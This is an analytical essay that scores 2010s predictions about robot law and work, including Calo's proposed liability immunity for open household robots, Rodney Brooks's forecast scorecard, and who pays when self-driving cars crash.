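# How legal and ethical predictions about robots from the 2010s turned out

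## What was predicted about robots and how a legal prediction can be scored

In the 2010s, a growing number of law professors, legislators, philosophers and economists published claims about how robots would affect the law and work. Most of them used "robot" to mean a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the physical world. That definition includes self-driving cars but not spam filters, although many of these writers also discussed software. Some claims were about who would pay when a machine hurt somebody and no human had done anything obviously wrong. Others were about the legal status of robots, the attachments people would form to them, or jobs. As of December 2026, enough time has passed to compare many of these claims with what happened.

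### Who made the predictions

Three law professors, Michael Froomkin, Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr, founded the We Robot conference to get lawyers and engineers thinking early about the conflicts robots would bring, according to the journalist Wendy Grossman's *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026). At the first meeting, in 2012, participants asked what difference, if any, robots make to the law. In 2015 they asked when in the life of a technology regulators should step in. By 2019, on Grossman's account, AI software seemed a more immediate danger than robots.

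In his March 2016 Robohub essay, *What the past of robotics law says about its future*, Calo set out the scholars' expectation that robotics would produce at least as many puzzles for the law as the internet had. He knew that ordinary law could cover many cases involving robots. He and a team of research assistants had gone through hundreds of American cases, including one from 1958, and in many the robot was incidental. When a robotic lawnmower injured a cameraman on a film set, the legal issue was much the same as if a stage light had fallen on him. In other cases the robot did matter. A Maryland court, for example, had to decide whether the mechanical puppets in a chain of family restaurants gave a "performance" for tax purposes.

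Legislators took up the subject a little later. In Britain, a House of Commons committee reported on robotics and AI in 2016, and a House of Lords committee reported on AI in 2018. In 2017 the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation. Its preamble suggests why legislators acted when they did. Robot sales had grown by an average of 17% a year between 2010 and 2014, and by 29% in 2014 alone. The Parliament also worried that if Europe waited, it would have to live with standards that other countries had set.

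Robot ethicists, a loose group of philosophers and computer scientists, had started earlier, with arguments about weapons, care for the elderly and the moral standing of machines. Labour economists tried to estimate how many existing occupations machines could take over.

### Four legal ideas

Most of the predictions about accidents rest on four legal ideas, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her wrist.

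In **negligence**, she can recover money from a person or company whose failure to take reasonable care caused the injury, such as an operator who sent the robot out with a worn brake. If everyone took reasonable care, her claim fails, however badly she is hurt. Courts also do not generally blame people for harm that no reasonable person would have anticipated, which is why lawyers worried about machines that learn and may behave in ways nobody planned.

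**Strict liability** applies regardless of fault. According to the European Parliament, the victim has to prove only the damage and a causal link between the damage and the robot's harmful functioning. Lawmakers have tended to reserve this rule for things that are dangerous even when handled carefully, such as explosives or wild animals.

**Product liability** is the responsibility of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products. Under the 1985 European directive, which was in force when the Parliament wrote, the pedestrian must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Proving the defect may be the hard part when a machine's behaviour depends on a large body of software.

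**Legal personality** is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, and sue and be sued. Humans and companies have it, but robots do not, so the pedestrian cannot sue the robot. A legislature could change that, but the pedestrian would gain nothing unless somebody also provided money or insurance to cover the robot's liabilities.

Fear of a responsibility gap motivated much of the writing. Such a gap arises when a robot clearly caused harm, but nobody was careless, nobody can prove a defect and no strict liability rule applies.

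### How to score a claim

Scoring starts with the exact wording, in the original document, because later summaries tend to drop the hedges.

The next step is to classify the claim as a forecast, a conditional forecast or a recommendation. A forecast is a claim that something will happen. A conditional forecast is a claim that something will happen if a certain technology or event arrives first. An example is the Parliament's view that traditional liability rules will not suffice where a robot can take autonomous decisions. A recommendation is a claim about what the law should do, and it can fairly be scored only on whether anyone adopted it. Legal writers often mix the three. A writer may forecast a surge in lawsuits mainly to recommend a statute, and the legislature may pass the statute even if the surge never comes.

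Scoring a prediction also depends on its date, because a claim without one can hardly ever fail, though it can still come true. Many authors gave no date or one far in the future. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

The scorer then has to state what would count as fulfilment, preferably before looking at the outcome. This is unusually open to argument in law. If somebody predicted in 2014 that "liability law will have to change", a new statute would fit the wording, and arguably so would a court ruling that extended an old rule or a manufacturer's contractual promise to pay for every crash.

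Last comes one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Held | The event happened, and by the stated date if there was one |
| Partly held | A substantial part of it happened, or it happened late or in a weaker form |
| Failed | The date passed, or the evidence settled the matter, without the event |
| Not yet due | The date still lies ahead |
| Condition not met | The technology or event that the claim presupposed did not arrive |

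"Condition not met" is the easiest of these to abuse, because a forecaster could excuse almost any failed prediction about robots by saying afterwards that real robots have not arrived yet. The condition must therefore appear in the original wording or be implied so clearly that a reader at the time would have assumed it.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, a review of one writer's forecasts about AI, gives each forecast 0 to 2 points for correctness and a separate grade of 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 means the thing was already generally known and 5 means there was no trend to go on. Grading difficulty is a good idea because a correct forecast of what everyone expected deserves little credit. But it requires knowing what people expected at the time, and evidence of that is thin for legal questions, so difficulty fits better in the reasons for a verdict than in a number.

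### A worked example: the missing 825,000

In paragraph 41 of its resolution, the Parliament repeats a Commission forecast that in 2020 Europe "might be facing a shortage of up to 825 000" specialists in information and communications technology (ICT). The same sentence forecasts that 90% of jobs will require at least basic digital skills, and the paragraph also recommends more flexible training, but only the shortage forecast is relevant here.

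The Commission had released the figure of 825,000 on 18 June 2015, according to CIO's *EU faces IT staff shortfall of 825,000, redoubles training* (2015). Other estimates were also in circulation. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, warned of a shortage of up to 900,000 "if nothing is done" in *ICT industry requires more skills to take off*. An undated European Commission factsheet put unfilled vacancies in 2020 at 500,000. The Parliament's own research service gave a newer figure of 756,000 unfilled jobs in *Digital skills in the EU labour market* (Kiss, 2017), less than a month before the Parliament voted for a text that used the 825,000 figure.

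Whether the forecast shortage came true depends on what "shortage" means. It could mean advertised jobs that stay unfilled, or the extra people firms would have hired had they existed, whom nobody can count. Hüsing, Korte and Dashja (2015), in *e-Skills in Europe*, a forecasting study from the research firm empirica, took three signs of a real shortage from the OECD: rising vacancy rates, vacancies that stay open longer, or rising wages. They added that vacancy and wage data by occupation were hard to get and to compare across member states. So there was no ready-made official count to check the forecast against.

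The indirect evidence is reasonably good. The European Commission's *Digital Economy and Society Index (DESI) 2020* (2020), in an extract on the digital-skills site Ikanos, reports that 9.1 million ICT specialists worked in the EU in 2018. That was 1.6 million more than four years earlier, nearly twice the predicted shortage. Yet 64% of the large enterprises and 56% of the small and medium-sized ones that recruited ICT specialists in 2018 found the posts hard to fill. Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *ICT workforce hits 10 million in EU, growth slows sharply in 2025* show that the number of specialists grew by 7.1% in 2020 itself. After the deadline, in 2024, 57% of firms with open IT vacancies still had trouble filling them, according to Eurofound's *EU set to miss ICT employment targets*.

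None of this yields the figure of 825,000. With 9.1 million posts filled in 2018, that many vacancies would have meant a vacancy rate of about 8.3% (825,000 ÷ 9,925,000). Surveys of whether firms found hiring hard cannot confirm or refute such a rate. Estimates of the existing workforce also varied with the definition used. For 2014, Hüsing and colleagues counted 7.5 million workers, while PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EUROSTAT*, a summary of an official release, gives nearly 8 million. The difference is more than half the shortage that the Commission was trying to forecast.

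The verdict is "partly held". There was a shortage both before and after 2020, but its size remains unconfirmed. Being literally correct earns the forecast little credit, because "might" and "up to" together allow any outcome from no shortage to one of 825,000, and the people who repeated the figure plainly meant readers to take it seriously. A literal reader could still argue for "held".

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

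The best model for scoring such predictions comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a founder of several robot companies. He complained that pundits could say anything about AI because nobody held them responsible for being right or wrong. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050, when he would be 95. Each prediction is dated "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. Some combine the first two to give a range of years.

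Brooks then coloured each date as it came due, according to whether he had been accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) lists 14 as accurate and one as too pessimistic, and the first "too optimistic" mark appeared that year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the list had "held up pretty well" and that he had been, if anything, a little too optimistic. He compares his record with a chart of twenty promises about self-driving cars that industry executives made around 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true.

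In the summer of 2026, Brooks closed seven more predictions ahead of their dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. That left 19 open, including his "not in my lifetime" for the first real accident in which the trolley problem is the deciding issue. Six of the seven were "no earlier than" forecasts that he counted as correct. One said that driverless taxis would operate in fifty large American cities no earlier than 2028; Waymo, the market leader, served five at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten during 2026. He conceded that he had missed the seventh, a "by 2026" forecast for space tourism. A stricter scorer would have left the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 as not yet due, even if the outcome is hardly in doubt.

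A "no earlier than" forecast counts as correct if the event happens late or never happens, so such forecasts are fairly easy to get right in a field where nearly everything runs late. Brooks has partly acknowledged this weakness. He had predicted a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars no earlier than 2021, and when he saw that nobody was working on one, he recoloured the forecast to mark it as too optimistic.

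In January 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for technology that looks like what he had said would take much longer to arrive, but works differently from what its promoters promised. The main case is the robot taxi. In 2018 he predicted that no robot taxi service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He concedes that Waymo now has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He declines to mark himself wrong because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open.

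In a Hacker News thread titled *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, the commenter bhelkey accused Brooks of "heavy handed rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had reported roughly 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. Brooks says that remote staff are believed to step in every few miles. These figures can both be true, because a disengagement means that the automated system gave up control, and a remote worker who tells a car to go around a parked truck has not taken control of it.

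Brooks can fairly say that he defined his terms before any such service existed. In January 2019 he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". But he is probably grading himself generously when he counts occasional advice as operating. A passenger who heard "not before 2032" in 2018 would have been surprised in 2024 to ride in a car with no driver. On the five-verdict scale, this forecast is partly held at best.

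Brooks's 2018 post predicted that the first, restricted driverless taxi service would arrive no earlier than 2022. His later scorecards give the year as 2021, although he says he has not changed that column. The error changes none of his results, but it makes the forecast a year easier to satisfy. An outside scorer might have caught it by checking the original post. *Assessing Kurzweil* provided outside scoring of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, which its author reassessed because he was dissatisfied with the accuracy ratings already online.

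In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an August 2026 essay, Brooks blames many bad forecasts on people who switch between different time scales. New research ideas, for example, take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and deployment has its own time scale. Legal predictions add at least one more. Before an appeal court can rule on a household robot, somebody has to build it and sell it in quantity, the robot has to injure someone, and that person has to sue and not settle. A lawyer who predicted the law correctly could therefore easily get the date wrong by ten years.

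### What the scores cannot tell

The predictions from the 2010s that people still quote are the striking ones. An article arguing that ordinary negligence law would cope well enough drew no headlines and few citations, so any collection of well-known predictions overrepresents dramatic ones. This probably lowers the success rate, since dramatic predictions require more to happen, but it might also raise it, because people like to remember lucky hits. The share of famous predictions that held is therefore a poor estimate of how well the field as a whole understood what was coming.

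Hardly any authors attached a probability to their predictions. "Might" and "could" cover everything from a remote chance to near certainty, so predictions worded this way can't be given a Brier score, the usual measure of how far stated probabilities lie from outcomes. Brooks's predictions have the same problem even though he gave dates, because he could have written "no earlier than 2028" whether he was 60% or 99% sure.

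Warnings are even harder to score, because a good one can prevent what it predicts. The 900,000 version of the ICT forecast included the condition "if nothing is done", but governments did act. By June 2015, four more countries had joined a European training programme that began in 2013. If the shortage turned out smaller than the Commission feared, the warning may have worked, or higher pay may have drawn people into the trade regardless. Crediting a warning requires evidence that somebody acted on it before the forecast date, and on a scale large enough to change the result. A handful of training schemes looks like a small part of the explanation for 1.6 million additional specialists in four years.

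Many of the legal predictions were warnings of this sort. A professor who writes that lawsuits will stifle an industry usually hopes that legislators will read the article and act to prevent it. Parliaments differ because they have some power to bring about the legal changes they predict. The European Parliament has less of this power than most. It cannot introduce a bill itself, so its 2017 resolution could only ask the Commission to propose one.

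## The prediction that lawsuits would hold back household robots

In the law review article *Open Robotics* (2011), Ryan Calo, then at Stanford, argued that American injury law might keep the most useful kind of home robot off the market, and that Congress should act before the first big lawsuit. He made a forecast about the market, a conditional forecast about investors, and a recommendation, and the three have fared differently.

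### From the PC to the courtroom

Calo's starting point was the personal computer. People bought early PCs as much for what they might do as for what they already did, since anybody could write a program for one. New programs attracted buyers, who in turn attracted more programmers. Calo thought home and office robots could spread in the same way if they were "open", meaning that they had no set function, ran software written by outsiders and had parts their owners could swap. The Roomba, iRobot's robotic vacuum cleaner, was closed because it did one job and ran its maker's software. If manufacturers sold only closed robots, he expected slower progress through a series of single-task appliances.

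His model of openness was Willow Garage, a Silicon Valley start-up that had built a research robot called the PR2 and an open-source operating system, ROS, to run it. In 2010 the company gave away 11 PR2s worth over $4 million in total, and a laboratory at Berkeley programmed one to fold towels.

Up to this point Calo was applying a familiar argument about the internet to machines. He added the problem of accidents. If a Roomba hurts someone in normal use, the victim knows whom to sue, because iRobot is responsible for both the hardware and the software. If an owner reprograms it, iRobot can blame the owner. The manufacturer of an open robot can't easily blame the owner for misuse or modification, because it prescribed no use for the robot and sold it to be modified. The fault might lie in the hardware, the operating system or any of several apps, and Calo thought it would be extremely difficult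 to find out which.

### The economic loss doctrine

PCs raise the same questions about cause and misuse, yet lawsuits did not overwhelm the companies that made them. Calo attributes this largely to a rule of American law called the economic loss doctrine. Under this rule, a buyer who loses only money when a product fails has to rely on the contract of sale and cannot sue in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence and product liability. In 1994, for example, a federal appeals court refused to let a customer sue IBM in tort over data lost when a disk drive failed. In *The Need to Be Open*, a later article for general readers, Calo explains that a buyer limited to a contract claim can recover no more than the value of the contract. Software companies reduced even that claim with disclaimers, which courts upheld.

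The doctrine stops where physical harm starts. Suppose a program crashes while a home robot is doing the ironing. If the robot simply stops, its owner has some creased shirts and at most a claim for what she paid. If it drops the iron on her foot, the doctrine no longer helps the manufacturer, and she can sue for the injury. Calo pointed to a judgment against the maker of faulty navigational charts after a plane crash that killed three people, and to suits over radiation machines that overdosed patients. (The distinction between harmless software and dangerous machines has since become less tidy, because families have sued chatbot companies over deaths.)

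This part of the argument describes the law accurately and doesn't depend on any forecast. The next step, from "victims can sue manufacturers" to "investors will stay away", is weaker. Calo based it on a guess that the first owners would probably be elderly or disabled people, with whom juries would sympathise, and that the manufacturers would be wealthy. One or more prominent cases, he wrote, "could move nearly every serious player to a closed model". He thought countries where suing is harder, such as Japan, might then take the lead.

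In Calo's view, lawsuits could hold back household robots even if the plaintiffs lost. Gun makers, one of his comparisons, had suffered from the cost and bad publicity of fighting lawsuits, many of which might have failed.

Existing law protected manufacturers more than this suggests, as Calo's own footnotes show. A company that makes a sound component is generally not liable when somebody else builds it into a defective machine. In 1984 an Oklahoma court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a defect caused by a later alteration. These rules would probably have protected manufacturers in some of the accidents he had in mind, though a manufacturer would still have had to pay lawyers to invoke them.

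### The immunity Calo wanted

He asked Congress to bar suits against manufacturers of open robots for injuries caused by how the owner chose to use the robot, by outside software, or by the owner's changes to the hardware. If an owner ran another company's yard-work program and the robot broke a neighbour's fence, neither the owner nor the neighbour could sue the manufacturer. They could still sue if the robot was unmodified and running the manufacturer's own software, or if they could show that the robot's negligent design was entirely to blame. Companies that wrote add-on software would get no immunity, because they know what their programs are for.

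Congress had given comparable protection before, in 1994 to makers of small aircraft, in 1996 to websites for what their users post, and in 2005 to gun makers. Calo rejected blanket immunity because it would remove a reason to build safe robots. He also suggested that the protection could lapse once the industry matured, and that owners could carry insurance priced by what the robot could do and how they used it. In an earlier sketch, the November 2009 blog post *Robotics & The Law*, he had also wanted Congress to consider immunity for harm caused by safety features.

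Calo wanted a presumption against suit unless the victim could show that the problem clearly came from the robot's design. But he had just argued that the cause of such accidents would be very hard to establish. Victims would therefore lose most of the hard cases, and the immunity would be wider in practice than the word "selective" implies. His rule would have moved much of the cost of unexplained accidents from manufacturers to victims, owners and insurers. That may be justified to support a valuable new industry, but only if the industry is about to arrive.

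### The market forecasts

The boldest forecast Calo cited came from Honda, which had predicted that by 2020 it would sell as many robots as cars. He took it second-hand from a 2009 collection of essays, so the company's exact wording is uncertain, but the forecast clearly failed. Honda still sold millions of cars in 2020, while its best-known robot, the humanoid ASIMO, never went on general sale.

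South Korea's government had set a goal of a robot in every home, by 2015 according to Calo's blog post and by 2020 according to his article. It missed both dates, although a target is not quite a forecast. Gorlick (2009), in *As robots become more common, Stanford experts consider the legal challenges*, reports that some analysts expected sales of personal robots to exceed $5 billion a year by 2015. The accuracy of that forecast depends on whether toys, drones and lawnmowers count as personal robots. iRobot had revenue of $94.2 million in the third quarter of 2010, so the analysts were expecting a market about thirteen times iRobot's annualized revenue.

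Bill Gates compared the robotics industry of 2007 with the PC industry thirty years earlier. Taken literally, the comparison implies that robots will be as common by the late 2030s as PCs were in 2007, so it is too early to judge whether it was right.

Calo's footnotes include an opposing forecast. In 2006 Colin Angle, a co-founder of iRobot, told *The Economist* that household robots would probably be relatively dumb machines designed for particular tasks, and that a swarm of them would take care of the house. So far, this has been the most accurate of the predictions.

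### What people got instead

Robots did enter homes in large numbers. iRobot had sold more than five million by 2011, and Brooks, another of its founders, put the total at 55 million in the summer of 2026. But these are cleaning robots, and iRobot hardly moved beyond them. Davis (2026) reports in *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000* that the company filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and came under new ownership. It made its American comeback in July 2026 with five more robot vacuums, none costing over $1,000. In *iRobot moves beyond robot vacuums with its first-ever cordless hard floor cleaner*, Wilmot (2026) describes another new product, a floor cleaner that is not a robot.

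In 2009 the technology forecaster Paul Saffo told Gorlick that some company would go bankrupt because of "a little bot that goes out of control". iRobot's bankruptcy does not confirm this prediction, because the company failed for commercial reasons. Cheaper rivals took its customers, and a planned sale to Amazon fell through in January 2024 after European competition regulators objected.

Willow Garage wound down in 2013, but a non-profit foundation took over the ROS software, which became a standard tool in robotics laboratories and in many companies that build commercial robots. Engineers thus adopted open robot software, but it never reached consumers in the form Calo imagined. Calo, who had advised a Robot App Store, imagined people downloading new chores for their robot much as they download apps for a phone.

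The public record as of December 2026 also contained no injury suit of the kind Calo feared, against the maker of a multipurpose household robot, though a claim settled privately would not appear there. The known suits concern other machines or other complaints. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a parking attendant is suing Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its delivery robots knocked her down in a university garage in autumn 2023. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) also reports that a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over a collision with a robot. In Calo's terms, a delivery robot is closed because it does one job, so the special difficulties he described with apps and modifications do not arise.

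A company developing household robots was taken to court in 2026, but nobody had been hurt. Popa (2026) reports in *Kyle Vogt's Bot Company is being sued* that a San Francisco host wants $12,000 from the firm for allegedly booking a home under false pretences and using it as a robot laboratory.

Congress never passed the immunity, but a few states, including Florida and Michigan, adopted something similar for cars. Their laws protect a carmaker from suits over defects that arise when someone else converts one of its vehicles to drive itself.

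The law that did restrict home robots was motivated by security rather than injuries. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, barred imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, as Constantin (2026) explains in *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*. The ban also covers new robot vacuums but not current models, Schenck (2026) reports in *The FCC's foreign robot ban declares war on robotic vacuum cleaners*. The FCC worried that foreign entities could collect sensitive data through the robots' sensors and that foreign suppliers could cut off American buyers, according to *Robotic vacuums may soon be banned. Here’s why* (2026). Calo had also worried about American dependence on foreign robots, but he expected lawsuits to cause it.

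### Home humanoids in 2026

NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, is the closest thing to the household robot in Calo's article. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, describes a soft-bodied machine, 5 feet 6 inches tall, that moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge. 1X started taking orders in autumn 2025. NEO costs $20,000, and Sifted reports that 1X also planned a $499 monthly subscription. According to The Robot Report, NEO was supposed to open doors, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. For chores NEO can't do on its own, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely.

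1X's *NEO Factory* (April 2026) called the response to the company's pre-order campaign overwhelming. 1X aims to build 10,000 robots in its California factory's first year, but The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reported that the early ones were going to internal testing. Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the target for the first private deliveries, while an undated Contrary Research profile, *1X*, says initial consumer deployments have started. Either way, very few households can have one yet. In October 2026, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

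Humanoids in general are scarcer than the publicity suggests. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 worldwide in 2025. Zhou thought only the low thousands were doing actual work, and that buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment.

### Liability, cost or clumsiness?

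Single-purpose machines won, as Calo feared they would. The question is whether liability had much to do with it.

If fear of lawsuits were holding back household robots, one would expect companies to have capable robots that they were afraid to sell. Brooks sees no sign of them. He writes that nobody has demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that can get around just about any American home, with its steps and clutter. Nor does he know of a solid demonstration of a robot that can help an old person out of bed or onto the toilet, the kind of work that Calo expected to produce sympathetic plaintiffs. Brooks is not neutral, since he has published predictions to defend and runs a robot company, but a single convincing demonstration would refute him.

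If lawsuits were holding back household robots, we would also expect the robots to have appeared first in countries where people sue less. Calo gave Japan as an example, citing its less developed product liability law, and said much the same of South Korea. Neither country has general-purpose robots that do housework.

Investors have also backed robot makers. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for workplaces, listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, raising about $465 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Nexithon Technologies puts Agility's revenue for the first half of the year at $174,362, so the valuation was roughly 7,000 times annual revenue at that rate. Workplace robots carry less of the legal risk that Calo described, because injured employees mostly go through workers' compensation. But 1X also found the money for a factory that builds home robots, without legal immunity or a test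 case to reassure its backers.

High prices have held back household robots more than the threat of lawsuits has. A PR2 was worth over $360,000, and by 2009 high prices had already helped cause several personal robots to fail, according to a newspaper report that Calo cites. NEO costs $20,000, twenty times as much as iRobot's most expensive new Roomba. That is about the price of a decent used car, though, and enough people have ordered a NEO to suggest that some households would pay that much for a machine that did the chores.

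The main obstacle seems to be that robots are still bad at chores. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) credits NEO with impressive hands that can sense touch and control their force, but concludes that it still needs reliable autonomy. The best numbers come from Figure, another humanoid company, which tested its robots in 30 homes they had never been in. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of trials, against 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. The tasks were tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels. A PR2 had folded towels in a laboratory sixteen years earlier. At 56%, a robot with three such chores to do would finish all of them about one time in six (0.56³ ≈ 0.18), if success at one chore doesn't affect the next.

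The difference between 9% and 56% came from better training data, and no change in liability law would have had the same effect. Calo could answer that immunity would have drawn in more engineers and money ten years earlier, and nobody can rule that out. But iRobot and the drone maker Parrot had both opened products to outside programmers before he wrote, without immunity. Those machines were small and light, so the risk was low. Fear of lawsuits may well have discouraged somebody from building a larger one, but it is unlikely to be the main reason nobody succeeded.

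### Verdicts

Calo warned that by waiting, the United States risked missing out on "this decade's transformative technology". Personal robots did not turn out to be that technology in the 2010s. He correctly expected closed robotics to advance slowly, one appliance at a time, but this prediction deserves limited credit because Angle had said much the same five years earlier.

The central claim, that crippling lawsuits over open robots would drive companies to closed ones, gets the verdict "condition not met". The verdict is fair because the claim presupposes homes with capable open robots, and Calo thought the first multipurpose robots were already on the market. He also claimed more broadly that legal uncertainty alone could discourage investment, even before any test case. The strong form of this claim failed, because investors still put money in while the uncertainty remained. A weaker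 form, that some investors hesitated, is impossible to check.

His fear that the United States would fall behind partly came true. American regulators now regard dependence on foreign robots as a security risk, and the country's best-known maker of home robots went bankrupt, but lawsuits caused neither. Congress did not adopt the recommended immunity.

NEO may produce the first injury case over a multipurpose home robot, but it would probably be an easier case than the one Calo worried about, in which a third-party app causes the injury. 1X builds the hardware, supplies the software updates and provides the remote operators. If a NEO drops an iron on somebody's foot while a 1X operator is steering it, the victim can bring an ordinary negligence claim against 1X as the operator's employer. The question of who should pay in Calo's case will stay open until somebody sells a capable home robot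 that runs third-party apps.

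## Who pays when a self-driving car crashes

Calo's fears about household robots were never properly tested, because nobody sold a capable one. Self-driving cars did provide a test, because companies put them on public roads and some of them killed or injured people. American legal scholars in the 2010s mostly agreed that carmakers would pay for more crashes as computers took over the driving. They disagreed about whether this would deter carmakers and whether courts could handle the cases without new legislation.

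Who pays for a crash depends heavily on who was supposed to be driving. Engineers sort cars into levels of automation from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the car may steer and brake for itself, but a human must watch the road at all times. This is called driver assistance, and Tesla's Autopilot is an example. From level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is switched on, which is called automated driving. At level 3, a human must still take over when alerted. A Waymo taxi with an empty driver's seat is at level 4. Press reports often call both kinds of car "self-driving", which makes the lawsuits over them seem more alike than they are.

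### What the forecasters expected

*The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (Marchant and Lindor, 2012) made the most pessimistic forecast. It predicted that there should be far fewer crashes if computers drive, but that in most of the remaining crashes the injured person will have no careless driver to sue and will turn to the manufacturer. The paper based this on a federal study of 5,471 crashes, in which drivers were the primary cause of 5,096 and vehicle problems were the primary cause of only 130, or about 2.4%.

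A rough calculation shows why that might discourage a manufacturer. Suppose ordinary cars have 1,000 crashes a year, of which 24 are the manufacturer's fault. If automation prevents 90% of them and the manufacturer is liable for the remaining 100, it pays for about four times as many crashes as before, even though there are 900 fewer overall. On these assumptions, the manufacturer pays for fewer crashes than before only if automation prevents more than 97.6% of them. The true threshold is lower, because human drivers in other cars would cause some of the remaining crashes. Marchant and Lindor concluded that liability "may deter manufacturers" from developing cars that would be safer overall.

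In *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* (2014), a Brookings paper, John Villasenor, who taught engineering and public policy at UCLA, thought existing law was "generally very well equipped" for cases involving driverless cars. He considered broad new statutes to protect manufacturers unnecessary, but supported a few narrow exceptions, such as protecting a carmaker when somebody else fits an automation kit to its car.

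The most careful forecast came from Glancy, Peterson and Graham in *A Look at the Legal Environment for Driverless Vehicles* (2016), a legal digest from the Transportation Research Board, part of the National Academies. They called their forecasts "probabilistic", although they gave no probabilities, and they stated their assumptions. They expected three stages:

- At first there would be few lawsuits. Most would accuse human drivers of using automation carelessly, for instance on a road where it was unsafe, and some would draw in the manufacturer for failing to warn drivers or stop them.
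- As cars took over more of the driving, plaintiffs would turn to manufacturers and attack their software, perhaps including how it behaves when a collision is unavoidable.
- Eventually lawsuits would become routine and much rarer, because the cars would crash less. A no-fault compensation scheme might replace them.

They also expected the first few cases to influence the law out of proportion to their number.

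In a 2019 article, law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin forecast that the rules on driver negligence and product defects would be "anachronistic and obsolete" once most accidents involved automated cars. They proposed replacing these rules with "Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility", under which manufacturers would be strictly liable for crashes. The article's abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Manufacturers' liability for crashes in automated vehicles*.

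### What makes a design defective

Under existing American law, the victim must prove that the car was defective. The defect can be a manufacturing error, inadequate warnings, or an unsafe design. Villasenor's example of a manufacturing error is a single car that leaves the factory with a flawed prototype of the braking software. The forecasters expected the argument to be mostly about design.

Most states judge designs mainly by the **risk-utility test**. The plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Suppose a company sells 200,000 cars without a $100 camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. Adding the cameras would have cost $20 million. If the company could have foreseen that they would prevent five deaths, and we value each death at $10 million, leaving them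 out saved $20 million but led to $50 million in harm, which points to a defect. If the cameras would have prevented only one death, the company has a good defence. Juries rarely make this calculation explicitly, and courts in some states also consider, or consider instead, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

Marchant and Lindor thought automated cars would do badly under this test even if they were much safer than human drivers, because a jury compares the car with a slightly better version of the same car, not with a human driver. After a crash, an expert can nearly always describe a software change that would have prevented it, and the cost of the change will look small next to a death. They thought many such cases would leave the technology "potentially doomed". In the 1990s, General Motors tried to defend a pickup truck by showing that it was about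 as safe overall as other vehicles, but a Georgia jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages. An appeals court later threw out the verdict.

Glancy and colleagues thought that in easy cases, such as a driverless car running a red light, the jury would instead compare the car with a careful human driver. Villasenor accepted that lawsuits would put pressure on manufacturers but welcomed that pressure because it would give them a strong reason to make their cars safe. All three views can be right about different crashes. Marchant and Lindor's argument is strongest for crashes in odd situations that no engineer anticipated, which should make up a larger share of crashes once a system is mature.

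Juries can also divide fault by percentage among the responsible parties. In many states, a defendant pays only its own share of the victim's losses. A victim who was partly to blame recovers less, and in most states a victim who bears more than half of the blame recovers nothing.

### Tempe, 2018: the safety driver takes the blame

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) says the car's lidar, a laser sensor that works in the dark, reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, early enough to stop. But Uber had disabled the automatic braking system, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a television show on her phone.

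Uber was developing automated driving, but it had hired a human to supervise this car at all times, so for assigning blame the case resembles driver assistance.

Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within eleven days, for an undisclosed sum. No court therefore decided whether Uber should pay if an ordinary driver would probably have hit her too, a question Marchant and Bazzi ask about the case. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

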